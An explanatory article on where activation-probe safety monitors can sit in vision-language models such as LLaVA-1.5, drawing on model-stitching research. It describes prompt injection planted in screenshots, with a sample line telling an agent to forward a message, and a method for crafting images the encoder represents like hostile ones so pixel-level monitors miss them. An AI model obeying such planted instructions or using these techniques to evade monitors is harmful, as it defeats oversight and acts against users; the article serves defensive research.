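# Where safety monitors should sit in AI systems assembled from separately trained components

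## How are these systems built, and where can a monitor read them?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text in reply. People use these models to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and scanned documents, and operate software from screenshots. Most have three parts. The encoder, a network trained beforehand on images, turns a picture into a list of vectors, which are rows of numbers. The connector, usually far smaller, converts those vectors into the form that a language model takes as input. The language model then processes the converted vectors alongside the user's text and writes the answer. Many systems that accept speech or other sound are built the same way, with an audio encoder in place of the image encoder.

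A safety monitor is a detector that reads a system's inputs, or the numbers the system computes from them, and flags hostile inputs, which are meant to make the system cause harm or follow an attacker's instructions. The developer of a monitor for a text-only model has to choose which layer to read. If the model is assembled from separately trained parts, the developer also has to choose which part. Different people trained the encoder on pictures and the language model on text, perhaps years apart, so hostile inputs may not be equally easy to detect in the encoder, the language model and the connector between them.

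### Why developers join separately trained parts

Developers build systems this way mainly because good encoders and good language models already exist, and joining one of each takes much less data and computing than training a whole system from scratch. In *BLIP-2* (2023), an early system of this type, the encoder and the language model were both frozen, meaning their weights didn't change, and only a small module between them was trained.

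In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined a 400-million-parameter vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. They trained only the connector, which has 50 million parameters, less than a hundredth of one percent of the whole. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures, the combined system scored 56.8 percent with the images and 42.3 percent without them. So a language model with no training on images could make real use of them through a very small connector. The benefit was limited on tasks that require comparing several images, where the pictures added only 1.8 points.

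Developers commonly train the connector first, on its own. It outputs visual tokens, vectors that each represent one patch or region of the image. The language model receives these alongside its text tokens (the word fragments into which it splits text). According to *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), training the connector first avoids giving the language model many unfamiliar visual tokens at once when its own weights start to change.

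The training that follows varies. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues built the original LLaVA by training the connector alone on 595,000 captioned images, then the connector and language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images. They did not train the encoder. *Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Model* (2026) describes a common longer schedule, which adds a final stage that trains all the parts together. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then moving straight to training all the parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion more.

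"Separately trained" is therefore a matter of degree. Lee and colleagues write that most current vision-language models are built by updating the encoder and language model together. But the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that Google kept the models' encoders frozen during pre-training. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) notes that comparisons of frozen and trained encoders have given mixed results. The audio system in *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026) starts from the older pattern, with a frozen encoder, a 16.4-million-parameter connector and a frozen language model. The difference matters for a monitor because a frozen encoder produces the same vectors whichever language model it is connected to, while joint training changes them.

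### One image through LLaVA-1.5-7B

LLaVA-1.5-7B dates from 2023 and is no longer a strong model, but researchers still study its internals because it is open and about as simple as the design gets. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) built it from CLIP ViT-L, an encoder that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions; Vicuna v1.5, a chat model; and a connector. They report that, on eight A100 processors, training the connector took about 6 hours and the second stage of training took about 20.

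The software first converts the image to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder then divides it into square patches 14 pixels wide, the size listed in the model's configuration file, Hugging Face's *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json*. This gives a 24 by 24 grid, or 576 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 color values at this point.

The encoder has 24 layers and represents each patch as a vector of 1,024 numbers. Its layers let patches exchange information, so the vector for one corner of a road sign also depends on the rest of the scene. LLaVA-1.5 takes these vectors from the second-to-last layer. Liu and colleagues had tested both layers on the original LLaVA, which scored 90.92 percent on a set of science questions with the second-to-last layer and 89.96 percent with the last. They guessed that CLIP's last layer captures more of the image's global, abstract properties and less local detail.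 CLIP also computes a vector that summarizes the whole image, which LLaVA discards. A monitor can still read that summary vector, but "encoder output" below means the 576 vectors that go to the connector, unless otherwise stated.

The connector is a two-layer MLP (multilayer perceptron): a matrix multiplication, a simple nonlinear function, and another matrix multiplication. It handles each patch vector v by itself:

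z = W₂ · GELU(W₁v + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, GELU is the nonlinear function, and W₂ turns those 4,096 numbers into another 4,096. The connector has 1,024 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 4,096 weights, plus 8,192 numbers in the two constant terms, for a total of about 21 million. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists a matching size for this connector. The connector outputs 576 visual tokens of 4,096 numbers each, the same width as the vectors the language model uses for text. If the request is thirty text tokens long, the image makes up about 95 percent of the combined sequence.

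The language model passes the sequence through 32 layers. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, and Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, both give that number. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

H(next layer) = H(this layer) + update(H(this layer))

H, the running total that researchers call the residual stream, holds one vector of 4,096 numbers for each position in the sequence. At the visual positions, it starts as the connector's output.

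| Stage | Data | Reading place |
|---|---|---|
| Resized image | 336 × 336 pixels, 3 color values each | |
| Patches | 24 × 24 = 576 | |
| Encoder, second-to-last layer | 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers | Encoder output |
| Connector | 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers | Connector output |
| Language model, after each of 32 layers | 576 visual positions plus the text positions, 4,096 numbers each | Residual stream |

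Li and colleagues write the system as nested functions. Their formula shortens to LM(C(E(x)), t), where E is the encoder, C the connector, LM the language model, x the image and t the text. A monitor can read E(x), C(E(x)) or a value computed inside LM. Only the last can depend on the text, because t enters at LM.

Even within LLaVA's language model, the request does not reach every position. Each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, and the standard prompt places the image before the request. Kitano and colleagues point out that the request therefore cannot change the residual stream at the visual tokens. A monitor that reads only those positions works from the image alone, at every layer. The text positions after the image, including the last one before the answer begins, can carry information from both the image and the request.

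Other designs depart from this path. Qwen3-VL also adds visual tokens to the outputs of the first three language-model layers. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) describes one Gemma 4 model that has no audio encoder, only a linear map from 40-millisecond slices of raw sound.

### Probes, thresholds and error rates

Some monitors are large, such as a second AI model that inspects every image, but those that read activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer) are mostly small. The smallest common one is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a vector of activations by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and returns a score. To train it, a researcher collects activations from inputs labeled hostile or benign and adjusts the weights until the hostile ones tend to score higher.

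In a toy case, each input yields only two numbers, a and b, and training has produced the score 2a − b − 1. An input with a = 1.5 and b = 1.0 scores 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.0. The monitor flags any input that scores above a chosen threshold. Four hostile inputs score 2.5, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.7, and five benign ones score 0.5, −0.6, −1.2, −1.5 and −2.0. With the threshold at 0, the monitor catches three of the four hostile inputs, a detection rate of 75 percent. It also flags one of the five benign inputs, so its false positive rate, the share of benign inputs it flags, is 20 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false positive but makes the monitor miss a second hostile input.

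Each threshold gives a different pair of numbers, so researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hostile input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The toy case has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one hostile and one benign input. The hostile input scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. A probe that scores inputs at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

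AUROC is convenient for comparing places to put a monitor, but a monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless in practice. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, 100 of them hostile. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the hostile images at a false positive rate of 1 percent will flag 90 hostile images and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. A deployed monitor needs a good detection rate at a very low false positive rate, which a high AUROC does not ensure.

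On LLaVA-1.5, a linear probe works just as in the toy case, with 4,096 weights on a residual-stream vector or 1,024 on an encoder vector. Each image produces 576 of these vectors, however. A researcher can average them, score each one separately, or, inside the language model, read a single text position near the end of the prompt. The choice matters because averaging dilutes small regions. If the dangerous part of a picture covers 12 patches, those patches make up about 2 percent of the average.

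Lee and colleagues tested a linear probe on visual tokens, though on a harmless task. Applied to the connector's output, it told object from background with an AUROC of 0.96, and the language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03. This is encouraging for monitoring images early, but recognizing an attack is much harder than recognizing that a patch is part of an object. Each probe result also applies only to one labeling task. Wu and colleagues explain that probes diagnose what is linearly decodable at a layer and depend on how the researcher sets up the task. A high score shows that the label can be recovered from the activations, but not whether the language model uses that information.

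### What makes an input hostile

Detection results mean little unless we know which attacks the monitor was tested against. The term "hostile image" covers very different cases, so it helps to sort them by where the hostile element is.

Some pictures are harmful because of what they show, such as gore or child sexual abuse. A person who looks at one can usually tell, even if the request that comes with it is ordinary.

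Harmful text in an image is different because the danger is in what the words mean. A photographed page with a dangerous request on it looks much like one with a recipe on it, so detecting that an image contains text does little to identify the danger.

An attacker can change what a model does by slightly altering an image's pixel values, often by too little for a person to notice. The image may still show an ordinary scene, and no object or legible word in it reveals the attack. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on models that control robots, describes the encoder as the primary interface through which such perturbations enter. It adds that the language model keeps the weaknesses it has when handling plain text.

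One of those weaknesses is prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. An agent is a system that takes actions, such as browsing or sending mail, and the instructions may sit in a web page it views as a screenshot. The wording can be as ordinary as "Forward this message to the address below", which a user might normally ask but which is hostile here because the user did not ask it.

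The last kind is the combined hazard, where the image and the request are each harmless but unsafe together. For example, "Encourage my friend to take one more step" is harmless when sent with a photograph of a treadmill, but dangerous with a photograph of the friend on the edge of a roof. The roof photograph is also harmless when sent with a request to call for help.

These kinds overlap. Planted instructions are often text drawn in an image, but an attacker can also plant them by perturbing an image. Most of the kinds have counterparts in sound, such as a spoken request instead of a written one. Still, they differ in where the evidence is. It can be in the scene, in the wording, in fine pixel detail, or in a relation between the image and something outside it, so there is no reason to expect that a monitor reading at one place will suit them all.

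Choosing where to put a monitor means weighing how well it detects each kind of input against the computation, delay and work it adds. The probe itself adds almost no computation, because the system already computes the activations it reads. Delay can matter much more. A monitor on the encoder's output can stop an image before the language model starts work, while a monitor deep in the language model has to wait for most of the layers to run. Li and colleagues warn that in robots, a safety check that adds delay can make a correct decision come too late. Developers also need labeled examples to train the probe, and they have to train and test again whenever somebody replaces the part that the monitor reads. False alarms also annoy honest users.

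## What does it prove when two separately trained models can be joined?

A small connector is often enough to let a language model answer questions about images. This does not necessarily mean that the image encoder and the language model already represented things in much the same way. If they did, where to put a monitor would matter less, because whatever made an image hostile would appear in a similar form on both sides of the connector. For more than a decade, researchers have used an experiment called model stitching to study whether models that can be joined have similar representations. They have mostly used pairs of image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories.

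### The experiment

Cut each of two trained networks, f and g, into an early part and a late part, so that f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)) and g(x) = g₂(g₁(x)). Then pass the output of f's early part through a small new layer T, the stitch, and into g's late part:

F(x) = g₂(T(f₁(x)))

Training changes only T and leaves both networks frozen. If F does about as well on the task as g did alone, researchers call the two networks compatible at that cut. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines the stitching penalty as the loss of F minus the loss of g.

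The stitch has to be too weak to learn the task by itself, or we could learn nothing about f and g from the result. It is usually a single linear map plus a constant, applied identically at every position in the image.

The method comes from Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They replaced the early layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, with layers from other networks. AlexNet alone got 43 percent of the test images wrong. With another network's layers and no stitch, the error rose above 99 percent, so AlexNet could not use the other network's activations directly. A trained stitch after the first layer brought the error back to 43 percent, whether the donor network had learned from the same ImageNet photographs as AlexNet or from Places, a collection of pictures of scenes. With the stitch after the fifth layer,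 the error was 50 percent for the ImageNet donor and 65 percent for the Places donor. Lenc and Vedaldi took this as a sign that early layers hold generic image codes and later layers are more specific to the task.

Bansal and colleagues made the bolder claim that all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations. Their results favored this "Anna Karenina" scenario over a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every trained network is different inside. For example, when they joined networks that had learned from unlabeled images to a network trained on labeled ones, the penalty stayed within about 5 percentage points at every layer. When they stitched in an untrained network with random weights as a control, the penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the stitch was not simply learning the task.

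*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes representational similarity, which is how alike two networks' activations are, from functional similarity, which is whether one network can do its job with the other's activations. Later work relies on this distinction. Scores such as CKA measure representational similarity by comparing how two networks arrange the same inputs. The paper found that the two kinds of similarity don't always match, because stitched networks that performed well sometimes had quite different CKA scores.

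### How far a connector resembles a stitch

In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder takes the place of f₁, the connector takes the place of T, and the language model's layers take the place of g₂. Like a standard stitch, the connector handles each patch vector separately. The system that Lee and colleagues built around GLM-5.2 resembles stitching even more closely, since they trained only the connector and left the language model unchanged.

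The likeness ends in several places, and most of them make a working connector weaker evidence than a working stitch.

Many developers also train the language model, as Liu and colleagues did with LLaVA. Bansal and colleagues explain that this undermines the test, because g₂ then has so many adjustable weights that it may perform well whatever f₁ supplies. In one of their experiments, full fine-tuning failed to distinguish a trained network from a random one. A good benchmark score from a jointly trained vision-language model is therefore weak evidence that its encoder and language model were compatible before joint training.

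LLaVA-1.5's connector is also more flexible than the classic stitch, because it has a nonlinear function between its two matrices. This extra flexibility can bridge very large differences between models. In *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, Traft (2026) used nonlinear stitches to feed the output of ResNet-50's early layers into the late layers of Swin-Tiny, a classifier with a different architecture, and got close to the original accuracy on ImageNet. Flexible stitches are useful for assembling networks from parts, but their success reveals less about the parts they join.

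A further difference affects how the connector can be trained. In ordinary stitching, f and g both accept the same input, so a researcher can compute g₁'s output for any picture and train the connector to match it. In a text-only language model, g₁ is the table that turns text tokens into vectors, so it has no output for a photograph that the connector could learn to reproduce. A caption could stand in for the image, but it leaves most of the picture out. Connectors are therefore usually trained on the final result, the text that the language model writes.

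*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) defines a stitching error for models joined across two kinds of data and shows that kernel alignment, the quantity CKA is based on, bounds the error after stitching. Well-aligned representations should therefore stitch well, but the bound doesn't show that representations that stitch well are aligned.

### What to train the stitch on

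The choice of training objective turns out to matter a great deal, both for whether a stitch works and for what its success means. There are three main options. Task loss uses the labels: for each image x with correct answer y, training reduces the error of g₂(T(f₁(x))) against y. Matching at the joint ignores the labels and reduces

‖T(f₁(x)) − g₁(x)‖²

which is the squared distance between what the stitch delivers and what g₂ normally receives. Matching final features reduces

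‖g₂(T(f₁(x))) − g₂(g₁(x))‖²

where g₂ stops just before the classifier that picks a category. The stitch is then free to deliver anything it likes at the joint, provided that g's last layers turn it into the features they would have produced anyway.

A toy case shows how the first two objectives can conflict. Suppose g₁ gives (1, 0) for every cat and (−1, 0) for every dog, and g₂ outputs "cat" whenever the first number is positive. A stitch that delivers (50, 300) for cats and (−50, 300) for dogs has zero task error. Its error at the joint is very large, because g₂ normally receives only (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Training on task loss doesn't favor these familiar vectors over the strange ones. A monitor fitted to g's usual activations might behave unpredictably on the strange ones.

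### Stitching large modern encoders

Until recently the evidence came from fairly small classifiers, often trained on the same data. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried two encoders of the kind used in vision-language models: DINOv2, trained on about 142 million images without any text, and SigLIP2, trained on images paired with text. They joined the two 24-layer models at various depths with a two-layer MLP much like LLaVA-1.5's connector, and tested the result on satellite photographs from 62 categories of land use. For comparison, a linear classifier on the final features of the unmodified networks scored 46.7 percent for DINOv2 and 53.5 percent for SigLIP2.

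These are the accuracies with DINOv2's early layers feeding SigLIP2's later ones:

| How they trained the stitch | Cut after layer 2 | After layer 14 | After layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 25.1% | 62.3% | 68.6% |
| Matching at the joint, then task loss | 33.1% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Matching final features, then task loss | 51.7% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

At layer 2, changing the starting weights of the same stitch between the same two networks doubled the accuracy. Mai and colleagues explain that with so early a cut, the training signal has to travel back through 22 frozen layers to reach the stitch, which is the only part that can change. If the stitch starts from random weights, the signal guides it poorly. Matching features at the joint reduced the distance there to the order of 0.001, but the frozen layers could enlarge the remaining difference, and the final features were still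 well off target.

So a stitch can fail because it was badly trained, even if the networks are compatible. The result also depends on how flexible the stitch is. When Mai and colleagues replaced the MLP with a linear map, accuracy at layer 2 was only 26.1 percent, so much of the compatibility at that depth seems to depend on the nonlinear stitch. In the other direction, with SigLIP2 feeding DINOv2, the linear map reached 50.3 percent and the MLP 53.8. It's hard to call two networks simply "compatible" or "incompatible" when the result depends this much on the direction, the depth and the stitch.

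At layer 22, the combined network scores well above both of its parents, but most of that gain does not come from combining them. The stitch was trained on satellite photographs and the parents were not, so it could have raised the score just by adapting one network to the task. To check, Mai and colleagues ran a self-stitch control, in which they cut a network, inserted the same trainable MLP, and joined the network back to itself, using the same data and training. This raised DINOv2 from 46.7 to 69.9 percent, and SigLIP2 reached 68.9 percent with its own self-stitch. The combined network scored 71.8 percent, about two points above the better of these controls.

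They repeated this with CLIP, using the same size of encoder and the same image resolution as LLaVA-1.5. With the cut after layer 22, the results form a grid, and the self-stitch controls lie on its diagonal:

| Early layers from | Late layers from DINOv2 | Late layers from SigLIP2 | Late layers from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 69.9% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| SigLIP2 | 72.2% | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| CLIP | 64.0% | 62.9% | 60.7% |

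The first network (the row) matters far more than the second (the column). Combinations that start with CLIP do worse, and stronger late layers recover only a few points. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak encoder may discard information the task needs, which no later network can restore. The effect is partly due to the cut at layer 22, which leaves only two layers for the second network. With the cut after layer 14, the networks that start with CLIP beat both of their self-stitch controls. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a powerful language model will make up for a limited encoder.

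One result does favor real compatibility. Mai and colleagues trained stitches to match final features on unlabeled images from LLaVA-1.5's general collection, with no satellite photographs. On the satellite task, these stitches came within a point of stitches trained on satellite images, and at identifying insect species they did slightly better than the specialized ones. A stitch that works on new kinds of images is probably doing more than memorizing which answer goes with which group of vectors.

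Mai and colleagues also put stitches to practical use inside a vision-language model. Some systems run two encoders side by side because each picks up details the other misses, but this roughly doubles the resources needed for encoding. Mai and colleagues let CLIP and DINOv2 share their first 14 layers and kept the rest separate. This kept 84 percent of the benefit of a full second encoder while using 39 percent of the resources it would add. When the two encoders shared 22 layers, the added resources fell to about 4 percent and the system kept 45 percent of the benefit on average, ranging from about 12 percent on one group of questions to about 82 percent on another. If designs like this become common, future systems will have joints inside the encoder as well as after it.

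### Compatible networks can work on different information

Critics of stitching accept that the stitched networks work. Their objection is to what others conclude from it.

An early sign of trouble was that stitching worked between more layers than expected. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined small classifiers at every possible pair of layers, expecting each layer to be compatible with one or two layers in the other network. Instead, late layers of one network could feed almost any earlier layer of another with high accuracy. The researchers suspected that the stitch was "hacking" the second network by giving it activations unlike its usual ones that still produced the right answer, but their tests of this idea were inconclusive.

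*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) provides much clearer evidence. Within a single network, any measure of similarity should rate each layer as most similar to itself. Stitches trained on task loss passed this test for only 64 percent of layers in a ResNet-18 classifier and 24 percent in a small transformer. Stitches that matched activations at the joint passed it every time.

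For each layer, they then trained a detector to recognize activations that the network doesn't normally produce, and measured how well it could tell stitched activations from ordinary ones. For task-loss stitches the AUROC was often close to 1, although the stitched networks mostly kept excellent accuracy. This is the toy case above, with (50, 300) in place of (1, 0), in real networks. It sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and the stitch began as a map that changed nothing, because training on the task moved the stitch away from a perfect match.

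Developers generally train connectors on task loss, so the same thing could happen at a language model's input. Visual tokens might be very different from the vectors the model receives for text and still lead to correct answers. Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers, so their result is a reason to check for this before reusing a monitor built for text.

Balogh and Jelasity do say that if even a stitch trained on task loss performs badly, that is good evidence that the two representations are not functionally similar. The results from Mai and colleagues cast doubt on this. They got 33.1 percent at layer 2 with a recipe close to Balogh and Jelasity's own, which starts with matching at the joint and then trains on task loss. A different start gave 51.7 percent. At least with large encoders, then, failure under task loss is also weak evidence about whether the representations are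 similar.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed that two networks can be compatible even when they use different information. They trained one network to recognize handwritten digits by shape, using images with random background colors, and another to classify by background color and ignore the digit. They then trained the stitch on images in which color and digit always went together, such as a 0 on red and a 1 on green. At every layer they tried, the color network could feed into the shape network, and the combination scored higher than the shape network alone.

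The color network might have let some information about shape through without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. They fed plain patches of color through a color network and then into a network trained only on gray digits. The combination classified the patches with 100 percent accuracy at every layer. They then replaced the first network's output with random data. They picked a random vector for each category, scattered random points around it, and stitched these clusters into a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 100 percent from the fourth block of layers onward, compared with about 76 percent for the network alone on real photographs.

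Smith and colleagues explain that by the later layers of a classifier, inputs of the same category form a cluster, so the stitch only has to move each cluster to a region that the second network associates with the right label. It does not matter whether the points in a cluster share a shape, a color or nothing at all. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise out so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell, as this explanation predicts. They add that not everything can be stitched to everything. Noise that entered the ImageNet network before its first two blocks gave accuracies below 5 percent.

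It is debatable how much of this applies to connectors. A classifier chooses from a short list, so a stitch can succeed by mapping each group of inputs to the right label. A connector has to support open-ended answers about the color of a car, the number of people in a room or the words on a sign. A small set of clusters couldn't do that, so the range of questions a vision-language model can answer is better evidence of shared information than any score in these experiments. But it is evidence only for the kinds of information those questions cover. If the training captions never mention some property of an image, training doesn't require the connector to pass it on in a form the language model can use.

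### Testing what the networks ignore

Smith and colleagues showed that ordinary stitching can miss a difference in the information that two networks use. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) presents a newer method meant to detect such differences. It traces the problem to invariances, which are differences between inputs that a network ignores. The color network above is invariant to shape, so a red 7 and a red scribble give it nearly the same activations, while the shape network responds to them very differently. Ordinary stitching never presents this pair to either network, so the disagreement stays hidden.

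The method starts by making such pairs on purpose. Athanasiadis and colleagues take an ordinary image x and a second image x′ that begins as random noise. They adjust the pixels of x′ over 200 steps to reduce

‖f₁(x′) − f₁(x)‖ / ‖f₁(x)‖

until the first network's early layers give almost the same output for both. Nothing in the procedure makes x′ look like x to a person, or to another network. The two are "identically represented inputs" for f₁, and the search produces one partner for every training image.

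Next, they train the stitch on the partner images, using the second network's response to each partner as the target, and then test it on ordinary images. In the colors and shapes example, suppose x is a red 7 and x′ is a red scribble. The color network gives both the same vector, "red". The shape network outputs "7" for x but gives no clear output for x′. Training on x′ therefore teaches the stitch to turn "red" into an unclear output. When tested on a real red 7, the stitch gives that same unclear output, while the shape network alone outputs "7". This mismatch shows that the two networks ignore different things. If they had ignored the same things, the shape network would have output "7" for x′ too, and the stitch would have passed.

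Athanasiadis and colleagues call the usual requirement forward compatibility, meaning that the second network can use the first one's activations. Backward compatibility means that inputs with similar representations in the first network also have similar representations in the second. Their test requires both, and it works only if the training target comes from the second network. If the target is a fixed label, x′ is given the same label as x, "7", and the disagreement between the networks disappears. Connector training has much the same limitation, because its targets are written captions and answers.

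The first trial of the test used networks with a known difference. One classifier was trained on images in which a colored pixel indicated the category, so it relied on the pixel and did little better than chance without it. Ordinary stitching rated this network highly similar, at the deeper layers, to one trained on normal images. Under the new test, the similarity soon fell to chance. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights scored much higher.

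In a second experiment, on the stitch itself, Athanasiadis and colleagues added pixel clues to the stitching data that were new to both networks. Ordinary stitches learned to use these clues. A trained stitch can therefore exploit a pattern that neither network had learned to use, and this can't be detected from the accuracy of the combined model. The new test greatly reduced the effect.

The result most relevant to hostile inputs comes from comparing robust and non-robust networks. A robust network has been trained on images slightly altered to cause mistakes, so that it gives the right answer more often on such images. In the main experiments, each color value could change by at most 8 steps out of 255, which is difficult to see. When Athanasiadis and colleagues joined robust networks to ordinary ones and used unaltered images, the networks appeared similar under standard stitching, but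 the new test showed a clear gap. It also showed that robust networks resembled each other more than the networks in any other pairing did, which standard stitching had not revealed.

Two networks can be interchangeable on normal photographs and still differ in what they ignore. Small changes to pixels exploit this kind of difference. Nobody could have told from the ordinary stitching scores alone which of the networks was easy to fool.

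One reason for caution about the method is that all of the networks were image classifiers, and most were small. The partner images were also less faithful at higher resolution. For the largest network, a transformer called ViT-Base, one version of the test failed a basic check because it could not find the perfect match between the network and itself. Athanasiadis and colleagues also admit that nobody has an independent standard of "true" similarity for judging such tests.

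The full test also cannot work on an encoder and a text-only language model, because it requires the second network's own response to the partner image, which a text-only model doesn't have. The first half of the method still applies, since it needs only the encoder.

### From ordinary images to hostile ones

In Lee and colleagues' system, the pictures helped GLM-5.2, a frozen language model, answer college-level questions. The encoder's output must therefore have contained information that helps to answer those questions, and a small network must have been able to convert it into a form GLM-5.2 could use. For ordinary images and questions, a working connector is good evidence of both. The evidence is weaker when the developers also trained the language model, because that model may have adapted to whatever it received.

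Success on ordinary inputs doesn't show how the joined model will handle hostile ones. The connector is trained to minimize average error on ordinary captioned images. Almost none of them contain carefully altered pixels, so the connector could handle such pixels in many ways without affecting its score. A model that reads signs and documents well will probably also read an instruction planted in an image, such as "Forward this message to the address below." But the training captions don't distinguish a user's instructions from a stranger's, and the model's benchmark score doesn't show whether its activations differ between the two.

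These stitching results don't show that a monitor will fail at any particular place. Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations, whereas a monitor has its own training and labels. The monitor may miss evidence that the language model uses, or detect evidence that the model never uses, just as stitches picked up pixel clues that neither network had used. So a developer has to test the monitor on hostile inputs at the place where it will sit.

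Searching for inputs that the encoder represents identically would be a useful part of that testing, because an attacker can run the same search. The attacker starts with a harmless photograph and adjusts its pixels until the encoder's output nearly matches its output for a hostile image. If the search succeeds, the connector and the language model receive almost the same vectors for both pictures, even if the pictures look very different to a person. A monitor that inspects the pixels might detect only a harmless photograph, while one that reads the encoder's output would at least have the same vectors as the language model.

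## What can a monitor at each place know in principle?

If two images produce exactly the same encoder output, the connector receives the same input for both, so with the same request every later monitor must give them the same score, whether it is a small probe or a large neural network. Several other limits can also be derived from the system's layout alone, without collecting any hostile images. These limits concern what information is available at each place, which can differ from what a small probe can read there.

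### No later place holds more about the image

Let Y be the label of an image, hostile or benign. The mutual information I(Y; Z) measures in bits how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. If half the images are hostile, activations that settle the label completely have 1 bit of mutual information with it, and activations unrelated to the label have 0. The data processing inequality is the theorem that computing on data cannot raise this number. For an encoder E and a connector C,

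I(Y; C(E(x))) ≤ I(Y; E(x)) ≤ I(Y; x)

This also follows without information theory. Any monitor M that reads the connector's output can be converted into a monitor M′ that reads the encoder's output h by putting a copy of the connector C in front of it, so that M′(h) = M(C(h)). M′ gives every image the same score as M, so any detection rate, false positive rate or AUROC achieved at the connector is also achievable at the encoder.

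The reverse need not hold, because the connector may turn two different encoder outputs into the same visual tokens. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) make a similar point about stitching in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. A layer maps its input to its output, but a map back may not exist. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers in image classifiers and found that stitching often worked better in one direction than in the other.

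The inequality applies to everything that passes from one stage to the next, taken together. CLIP's summary vector, which LLaVA discards, might hold information that is missing from the 576 patch vectors LLaVA uses, and the extra visual tokens that Qwen3-VL adds inside its language model must be counted as part of what passes between stages. Inside the language model, the inequality applies to all of a layer's positions together, so a single position can still gain information about the image. The last text position, for example, starts with none and receives it from the visual tokens over successive layers, so a probe there may improve with depth even though the layer as a whole gains no new information about the image.

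A monitor on visual tokens can get information about the request only if the request comes before the image in the prompt. Otherwise, the request cannot affect the activations at the visual positions. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* by swapping requests of equal length in Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. With the image first, the activations at the visual positions did not change at all. When they put the request first, deep visual activations changed by up to 155.7.

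If a hostile image makes the model answer the same request differently than a harmless image does, the outputs of both the encoder and the connector must differ between the two images, because identical inputs to the later components would give identical answer probabilities. A successful attack therefore always leaves some trace at both places, but the trace may be very hard to read and may look nothing like the attacks the monitor learned from.

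### When the connector is linear

A linear connector computes z = Wh + b from each encoder vector h. Put a linear probe on z, with weights u and constant c, and its score is

u·z + c = u·(Wh + b) + c = (W′u)·h + (u·b + c)

where W′ is the transpose of W, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. The right-hand side is a linear probe on h. Every linear probe on the connector's output is therefore a linear probe on the encoder's output with different weights.

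To go the other way, start with a probe v on h and look for a u that satisfies W′u = v. One exists for every v if W has full column rank, which means that no two different encoder vectors give the same z. The formula is

u = W(W′W)⁻¹v

and it works because W′u = W′W(W′W)⁻¹v = v.

For a small example, take the earlier toy probe with two inputs, 2h₁ − h₂ − 1, so v = (2, −1). The connector outputs three numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ + 3). The rows of W are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and b = (0, 0, 3). Working through the formula:

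- W′W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3).
- (W′W)⁻¹v = (5/3, −4/3).
- u = (5/3, −4/3, 1/3), and the new constant is −1 − u·b = −2.

The original probe scores the input h = (1.5, 1.0) at 1. The connector turns h into (1.5, 1.0, 5.5), and the new probe gives 2.5 − 1.33 + 1.83 − 2 = 1. The weights (2, −1, 0) with the constant −1 would work equally well, since the third output adds no information to the first two. The formula gives the shortest weight vector u that works.

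Now suppose the connector outputs only h₁ + h₂. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become 1, although the original probe scores them 1 and −2. No detector that reads only this output can tell the two inputs apart.

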